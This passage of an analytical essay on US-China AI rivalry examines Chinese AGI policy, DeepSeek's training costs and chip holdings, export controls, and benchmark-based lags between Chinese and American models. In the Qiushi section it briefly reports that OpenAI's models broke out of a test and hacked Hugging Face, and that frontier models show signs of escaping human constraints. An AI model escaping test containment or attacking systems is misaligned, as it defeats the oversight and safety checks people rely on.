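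His evidence about local government is stronger. In 2023 the city of Beijing promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new routes to general AI, including brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai divided general AI into subfields in April 2025. The Sceptic in the ChinaTalk debate replies that the details of such policies are about healthcare, urban management and self-driving cars. Both are right, because officials were funding general AI by name but mostly wanted ordinary services from it.

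The other main piece of evidence comes from the city of Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two projects in the same development zone. In May 2021, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and the zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", which would at first supply local industry with AI. In November 2022, a group led by Peking University founded an institute there to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions in which officials could test policies and study how crowds move or opinions spread.

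The simulator's designers also hope it will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, the institute's chief scientist and a former professor at UCLA, thinks real general intelligence requires "embodiment", in which an AI guided by built-in values learns by acting in the world or in a close simulation of it, whereas language models learn from a fixed stock of text. In Zhu's scheme, an AI would help run a city and get better at it by learning from the experience. China's main science funding body included simulations of this kind in its 2025 guide to AGI research.

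Chinese public money funds scientists who are trying to build AGI in the strict sense. Hannas and colleagues go further and write that the national government shares the goal and that China and the United States are in a race. Their endnote cites two sources, neither of them a statement of national policy: DeepSeek's description of itself and their own research group's earlier study of Chinese institutions working on AGI.

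The computing power behind the Wuhan project was also modest. The city's AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, roughly what one H100 performs in 16-bit arithmetic. If the figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, the centre had about as much computing power as 400 H100s. The project still deserves attention because Zhu's approach is meant to need less data and might need less computing too. Analysts who watch only for giant chip clusters could miss it, and Hannas and colleagues reasonably complain that the United States has no reliable system for tracking such work.

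### What the national plans aim for

In the 2017 plan, the State Council set 2030 targets for industry size of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for core AI businesses and more than 10 trillion for related ones. In its August 2025 policy on the "AI+" (or "AI Plus") initiative, it set targets for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Johnson describes the 2025 policy's goals as "AGI-linked targets", but China could reach 90% adoption with AI no more capable than what it already had.

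AI is far more prominent in the 15th Five-Year Plan than in the previous one. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan. But the closest the new plan comes to AGI is a clause on exploring general AI, and the government's annual work report, released the same month, doesn't mention general AI. Costigan infers in the DigiChina forum that officials see it as a long-term goal, important enough for a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

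The priorities looked much the same eight months later. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said AI Plus would concentrate first on mining, work at heights and emergency rescue, according to Caijing's *国家发改委* (2026).

Several analysts have concluded from this record that Beijing isn't racing to AGI. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* presents efficiency, adoption and robotics as the races that interest China. It closely follows the argument that Chan, a Brookings fellow, made to Congress, so the two count as one opinion.

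The Sceptic also cites Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's statement that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI, and Baidu's months-long wait in 2023 for a licence to release its chatbot. The Believer reasonably dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy. The wait for a licence is also weak evidence, because the rules delayed the chatbot's public release but didn't stop Baidu from training a better one.

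The government's interest has grown since that debate. In early 2025 ChinaTalk described AI as one of many technologies that Beijing cared about. In September 2026 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that it was "far and away the technology they care the most about". But Sheehan thought that Xi saw AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders, unlike Americans, did not see every advance as a step towards AGI.

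The evidence partly supports the claim that the Chinese state seeks AGI. Public bodies fund research aimed at AGI, and the national plan allows for exploring it, but no known national policy makes it the goal.

### Following the money

A crash programme to build AGI needs a great deal of money concentrated in one place. Chinese spending looks small compared with American spending, as the table shows, and the public part of it is scattered.

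| Who | When | US dollars per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, finance for AI and related industries | Five years from January 2025 | 28 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Alibaba, cloud and AI hardware | Three years from early 2025 | 17.5 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Amazon | 2024 | 77.8 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Microsoft | 2024 | 75.6 billion | ChinaTalk |
| Google | 2024 | 52.6 billion | ChinaTalk |
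| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | 2026 (planned) | 650 billion | Chan |

The American figure for 2026 works out to about $160 billion per company, roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly average. The comparison leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and the other big Chinese spenders, and a dollar may buy more in China, but neither factor seems likely to close the gap.

The Bank of China's trillion yuan is a mix of loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing, not the budget of a national project. It covers robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as AI models and chips. An earlier state "AI megaproject" spent about $300 million on dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry included general AI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to have data centres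 with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The Believer answers that China would build such clusters if US export controls didn't deny it the chips. The Sceptic replies that China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several large clusters, but that their owners had spread them over many small sites and left many idle. This seems to me the most useful exchange in the debate, because a government in a hurry could have ordered the owners to pool their chips, and China's government had not done so by early 2025.

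The 2026 plan contains evidence on both sides. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a national network that would pool computing power, but its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. Triolo notes that the planners also want to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters. This is the closest the plan comes to preparing for a crash programme, though such clusters would also serve ordinary commercial AI.

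China does have a crash programme for chips. Chan told Congress that it was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own semiconductors, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to do it. At the November 2026 briefing, another planning official invoked the "whole-nation system", the Party's term for mobilising the state, companies and laboratories together. He applied it to core technologies in key fields and didn't mention AGI, according to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (2026). Those who think China is racing to build AGI can argue that an AGI programme would need chips first, but a country would also put chips first if a rival had cut off its supply.

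Nobody has produced public evidence of a state crash programme for AGI. A secret one remains untested.

### Qiushi on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

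Translation is also a problem here, because some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", which need not mean AI improving itself at runaway speed. But Qing Yuan also wrote that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, so the stronger reading isn't far-fetched. The version that *Qiushi*'s website published on 27 November under a different title is a reprint of the passage, not a second warning.

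The sentence had a precedent on the same website. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the commentator Zhong Yan wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong Yan blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer.

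The November essay is some evidence of belief in very powerful AI. The Believer had argued in 2025 that nobody fears extinction from a technology they think will never become powerful, and the Party's journal has now printed that fear. However, the fear appears in one passage of a long essay and may be the journal's view rather than the leadership's. The essay also appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, when China had reason to present itself as the responsible power.

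Qing Yuan's essay says much less about a race. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has a stronger motive to get there first and to stop others from getting there, but the essay recommends neither. It calls for human control, monitoring and emergency systems, and room for industry to experiment. It also proposes that countries begin cooperating on uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, and it criticizes export controls. It does not call for slowing down. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing had dismissed some earlier warnings as "fearmongering" and seen calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

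The planning agency's announcement on AI law at the 3 November briefing is similar. Wang promised faster work on a comprehensive law, safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, and a push for developers to report incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed supervision. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) presented these plans as a safety valve on a runaway technology. But China still had no national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted, although the State Council had been working on one since mid-2023. The announcement is evidence of caution about how companies develop and use AI, but a state can write such rules while racing to build AGI, and most of the risks Wang listed, such as job losses, deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots, have little to do with AGI.

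### OpenAI's letter and the fear of starting a race

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for the government's AI Action Plan. OpenAI described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in ChinaTalk). It also asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and warned that without it "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

The date matches the 2017 plan's ambition to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so OpenAI could defend its sentence as a claim about leadership in AI, but the sentence is not evidence that China is racing to AGI. OpenAI also had a motive to exaggerate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that the real race was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. That motive doesn't make OpenAI's claim false, but OpenAI offered no inside knowledge of what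 Chinese leaders intend, so its claim adds little to the public documents.

A more serious worry is that talk of a race could start one, as the Commission's proposal could. American officials could then cite the Chinese programme they had provoked as proof that they were right. Thompson often hears people argue that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. If people in Beijing reason the same way, both countries will race even though each would prefer that neither did.

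Sheehan told Thompson that this dilemma is real, but he doubted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. He said nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that AI would let one country neutralise another's deterrent. If they are right, coming second would be less disastrous and both sides would have less reason to hurry.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialised programming within a year. Liu wrote that if he stopped work, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply with everyone. But Liu was describing competition between companies, which would exist whatever officials in Washington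 said about China.

The best evidence that American behaviour can set off a Chinese state programme comes from chips. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, but Chan credits the restrictions on Huawei and the export controls of 2022 and 2023 with sharply accelerating the effort. Those measures cut Chinese companies off from their suppliers. Talk of an AGI race has had no comparable effect so far. The Commission called for its Manhattan Project in November 2024, and sixteen months later China's planners included only a single clause on general AI, about exploring the paths to it.

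## DeepSeek's chips and training cost: the claims of January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step before answering. Within days, Americans were repeating the claims that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for less than $6 million and that it secretly held 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US law had never let it buy. These claims are in tension, because a company with that many secret chips is poor evidence that chips no longer matter, but people used both to argue that US export controls had failed.

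DeepSeek had substantial backing before its sudden fame. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023.

### The reaction in January 2025

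By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia's shares fell by 16.9% and the Nasdaq index by 3.1%, The Express Tribune reported. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen put Nvidia's one-day loss at more than $600 billion. Investors apparently reasoned that if a good model needs few chips, Nvidia will sell fewer of them. Patel and colleagues expected the opposite, because cheaper AI attracts more users. They reported that DeepSeek's models were already pushing up the price of H100s. Nvidia's shares had regained most of the loss by March.

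The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 added to fears of a missile gap. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, described an administration as surprised as the investors were. The comparison fits the shock but not the technology, because the United States had no satellite in orbit when Sputnik went up, whereas Allen judged DeepSeek's January models to be about as good as the best American ones of the previous summer. He thought the press coverage was out of proportion to the achievement and attributed some of it to novelty, since people using free chatbots had never before been able to watch a model reason.

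### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek published the calculation behind its cost figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It counted GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. Training V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000 and the final tuning 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800s, so the work would have taken about 57 days with all of them running.

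DeepSeek kept the training cost down partly through the design of the model. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them.

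Outsiders can check whether the total is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large training runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to what DeepSeek reported. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a similar figure, 2.1 million H100-hours, for a later American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, though that model uses only about 5 billion parameters per token.

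These checks are limited because they rely on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens, and no outside auditor has seen the company's logs. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the parameters don't show how much text it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text, the true cost would be nearly twice as high.

DeepSeek disclosed the main omission from its total, which covers only V3's "official training" and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Allen told Congress that hundreds of such experiments came before the final run. He also said that the total left out post-training, which isn't quite right, since it includes 5,000 hours of it. DeepSeek reported no serious failures during the official run, but the total would exclude any failed attempts before it. It also excludes the salaries of about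 150 employees and the cost of running the model for users.

The $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of buying the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, with another $944 million in operating costs. They compared quoting the $6 million figure to presenting one line of a product's bill of materials as its whole cost. But calling $1.6 billion the cost of V3 would be just as misleading, since the two companies share those servers and also use them for trading, research and other models.

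*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fair comparison, between the training runs of V3 and Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter Meta model that performed no better. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek. At $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. V3 was therefore cheap to train, but not astonishingly so for its date. Patel and colleagues also cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three quarters every year, and V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model people most often compared it with.

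DeepSeek's cost claim has held up as worded, subject to the doubt about the tokens. But DeepSeek's own report, already public in January, contradicts the popular version of the claim, that a Chinese company had built a leading model from scratch for under $6 million.

### R1's $294,000

When R1 came out, DeepSeek didn't disclose how much computing it had used to turn V3 into a reasoning model. Patel and colleagues wrote that this was "not an accident". In their view, the figure would have shown that the company had more chips than it admitted.

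DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, in the journal *Nature*. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), puts the total at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek used the remaining 5,000 to create training examples. The total excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model, for which DeepSeek disclosed that it had used A100s.

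If these figures are right, R1 needed only about 5% as much computing as V3, so the suspicion was wrong. DeepSeek may have had other reasons for its silence in January.

A Reuters story carried by CTV News soon compared the $294,000 with the much higher figures reported for American rivals, as earlier coverage had done with the old figure. But R1 was built on V3, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the sum came on top of the roughly $6 million spent on that base model. Together the two runs come to $5.87 million. Peer review adds a little confidence, but journal referees don't normally inspect a company's data centres.

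### Fifty thousand chips

The claim that DeepSeek had secret chips came from Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. In a CNBC interview on 23 January (TipRanks, *Musk and Scale AI's CEO Suggest that DeepSeek Has More NVDA Chips*), he said, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because having them broke US export controls. He gave no source. Four days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview (Fortune, 2025).

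Musk's reply attached a famous name to the claim but added no information. As the claim spread, it was stated with more certainty. The Express Tribune wrote that Wang had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of banned H100s, and printed his sentence without the words "my understanding is".

On 31 January Patel and colleagues published a more detailed estimate. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 *Hopper* chips, and added that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". The Hopper family also includes the weaker H800 and H20. The matching number suggests that Wang had heard SemiAnalysis's estimate, or something from the same sources, and that "Hopper" had become "H100" in the retelling.

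The table shows SemiAnalysis's estimate of the mix of chips, as Allen reported it, including High-Flyer's older A100s. The third column gives each batch in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Estimated number | H100e | Could a Chinese company lawfully import it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,150 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
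| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, without a licence until April 2025 |
| All four | 60,000 | 27,650 | |

The 50,000 Hopper chips have about as much processing power as 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's version implies. Most of the chips are H20s, but these provide less than a fifth of that power. If the 50,000 H100s in Wang's version had worked perfectly together, DeepSeek could have repeated V3's training run every two or three days.

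The legal difference is even larger. In Wang's version, all 50,000 chips were obtained in breach of export rules, whereas in SemiAnalysis's only the 10,000 H100s must have been, and only if they were in China. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, which could include renting them abroad, and renting was generally lawful at the time. But they also thought DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres.

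The total is also uncertain, because Patel and colleagues wrote of DeepSeek's "orders" for many more H20s and it is unclear how many had arrived. CSET, a Georgetown research group, cited the same analysts for a more cautious figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s.

DeepSeek has said only that it trained V3 and R1 on H800s. This has some technical support, because many of DeepSeek's inventions work around the H800's slow links to other chips, and a company with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to develop them. Allen credited this point to the analyst Ben Thompson and called it strong evidence. He thought it showed that DeepSeek used many H800s and that a model like V3 can be trained on them, but not that DeepSeek had no other chips. He noted reports in the Chinese press that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, and added that a company with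 smuggled chips would have strong reason to hide them.

Nvidia defended DeepSeek in a statement that Saleem reported in January in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. In June 2025 a US official accused DeepSeek of evading the controls and helping China's military. Nvidia replied that its own review pointed to "lawfully acquired" H800s, not H100s, according to Asia Times. Nvidia knows who bought H800s from it, so its statements are some evidence about those chips. It is much less able to know who ended up with smuggled H100s, and finding any would have embarrassed the company.

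Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s has not held up. Nobody has produced evidence for it, and the only detailed estimate, by SemiAnalysis, gives a fifth as many. That estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and nobody has published a count to check it against. Wang's broader point, that Chinese laboratories had more chips than people thought, may well be right.

### The House Select Committee's report

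On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan report that called the company a serious threat to national security. Much of the report covered where DeepSeek sends its users' data, how its chatbot censors political subjects, and whether the company had copied American models. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips" and that the company may have got them by circumventing export controls.

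The committee took the number from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). It is the total in the table above, including A100s. SemiAnalysis was estimating all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use between them, for trading as well as AI. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips, about 3% of that total, so the phrase "developed using" goes far beyond what SemiAnalysis estimated.

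The report was dated 16 April 2025, when all four types of chip needed a licence for export to China, but the H20 had needed one for only a week. By SemiAnalysis's figures, five-sixths of the chips were of types that Chinese companies had been able to buy lawfully. Yet a reader who learned that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of restricted chips could easily conclude that it had smuggled them.

The House report, Allen's testimony and CSET's summary all cite SemiAnalysis for the size of DeepSeek's fleet, so none of them counts as a second source. Someone who saw the figure in several respectable places might think it was well confirmed, but no one had checked it further since SemiAnalysis published it.

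The committee asked Nvidia for information on customers in 11 Asian countries, especially those in Malaysia and Singapore, who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". It said its large reported revenue from Singapore reflected customers' billing addresses, and that the chips went elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan but not to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*.

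In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused Nvidia's engineers of helping DeepSeek train more efficiently. In a letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), he quoted a statement in internal Nvidia records that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's own report, and the phrase about "optimized co-design" that Moolenaar quotes with them is in its introduction. Nvidia's staff probably copied both from the report, in which case the records don't independently confirm DeepSeek's cost figure.

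Moolenaar's letter weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek did not train V3 on H800s. He complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier results from H800s, which makes little sense unless DeepSeek did train V3 on them. The records date from 2024, and The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* notes that Nvidia had sold H800s in China before the 2023 controls. Moolenaar accepted that nothing public at the time marked DeepSeek as a military supplier.

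### The Blackwell allegation

A more serious accusation came in December 2025, when The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper and has never been lawful to sell to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the allegation that buyers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited until the equipment had passed inspection, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China.

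In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also said that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical traces that might reveal its use of American chips. If so, finding no traces in the released model would be as consistent with the accusation as finding them.

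This is better evidence than Wang's remark because journalists and a government official made the same specific claim, about a named type of chip, and the official had access to intelligence. But no proof has been published, and the official may have relied on the same sources as The Information. The claim is also weak evidence about V3 and R1, which came out a year earlier.

The accusation that DeepSeek trained on smuggled Blackwells is untested, and the government has published no finding on it. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which would require American exporters to get a licence before supplying it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) announced that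 they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Their statement doesn't mention DeepSeek, but the omission means little because the statement was mainly about another company, Megaspeed of Singapore.

### What DeepSeek showed about export controls

Many commentators concluded in January 2025 that the controls had failed. They plainly had failed if the aim was to keep Chinese companies from training models close to the best American ones. Allen told Congress that the claim had "some merit".

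Allen's explanation is mostly about the year between the US export rules of October 2022 and their revision in October 2023. The 2022 rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because Nvidia would need years to design a new one for China. But Nvidia builds its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It used the same mechanism to slow the links on finished A100s without reducing their processing power, so it had a chip it could legally sell to China almost at once. Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that the policy wasn't working. It didn't change the limits until October 2023, and in the year between the two rules Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion.

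If Nvidia is right that DeepSeek acquired its H800s lawfully, they date from the period between the 2022 and 2023 export rules. V3 was therefore a test of the 2022 rules, which did badly, but not of the 2023 rules, because a company can keep training models for years on chips it already has. Patel and colleagues made the same point when they called the lag in the controls the key to DeepSeek's large cluster.

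Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the controls mattered more than ever, NBC DFW reported. He had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the controls hold back his Chinese competitors, just as Nvidia had a commercial interest in the opposite one. Helen Toner of CSET, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that revoking the controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), an essay in The Wire China, called for smarter controls, arguing that computing power still decides who leads in the long run. Even Wang, in the interview that made his number famous, said that the controls would limit Chinese laboratories from then on (Zafar, *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*).

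The best evidence that the export controls were working comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, though he might have wanted the controls relaxed.

Another argument is that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the controls had probably led to DeepSeek's efficiency, and the techniques DeepSeek invented to work around the H800's slow chip-to-chip links support that view. But DeepSeek published its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy them almost immediately. Once everyone uses the same methods, a company with ten times as many chips can again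 do roughly ten times as much with them. Efficiency helped DeepSeek catch up with existing models, but that doesn't show it could overtake a rival with the same methods and more chips.

The claim that the controls had failed is partly right, because their first version let through the chips that DeepSeek needed. The stronger claim that advanced chips no longer matter much doesn't follow from V3 or R1, and DeepSeek's founder disagreed with it.

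The Blackwell allegation revived the argument a year later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that smuggling on this scale showed how dangerous it was to export any AI chips to China. His former colleague Saif Khan saw it as a sign of how badly Chinese companies lacked their own chips. These views are compatible, since export controls can cause a shortage even if some chips are smuggled through. In November 2026, experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) thought tighter restrictions were limiting access to chips in the short term but giving Beijing another reason to develop its own chips.

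## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Americans were arguing about the gap between Chinese and American models well before DeepSeek's releases. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, the South China Morning Post reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry and benefit China or somebody else.

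That June, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding replied in *Foreign Affairs* that these fears were overblown. CSET summarises their article, *The Illusion Of China’s AI Prowess*, as arguing that Chinese AI lagged behind American AI and that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology.

Some reassuring estimates were as confident as the alarming ones. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in late 2022, after ChatGPT's release and the first chip controls, some experts put American technology three years or more ahead of China's. Test results now make it possible to check both kinds of estimate.

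### Turning test scores into months

To express the gap in months, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score, finds the first American model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, which can be much longer, is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American score.

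Most single tests can't be used to compare models over several years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI, the research group behind the smuggling estimate, addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests on one scale. Each test has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability C should score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results together, so a model doesn't need to have taken every test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

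A lag in months depends on how fast the best score is rising as well as on the size of the gap. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap equals a lag of about six months. Before that, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, and the same gap would have equaled a lag of 14 months.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has 157.3 points in Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. The first American model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which has 158.6 points and was released on 5 March. K3 was therefore 133 days, or about 4.4 months, behind. Calculating the lag from the trend of 14 points a year happens to give the same result, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leader when K3 came out, was 5.15 points ahead.

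The lag estimate is misleadingly precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the American scores are exactly right, a score of 154.7 would mean a lag of about seven months, and 159.7 would mean about three.

The same rule gives the following lags for other Chinese models in Epoch AI's data.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag in months |
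|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8.5 |
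| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 |
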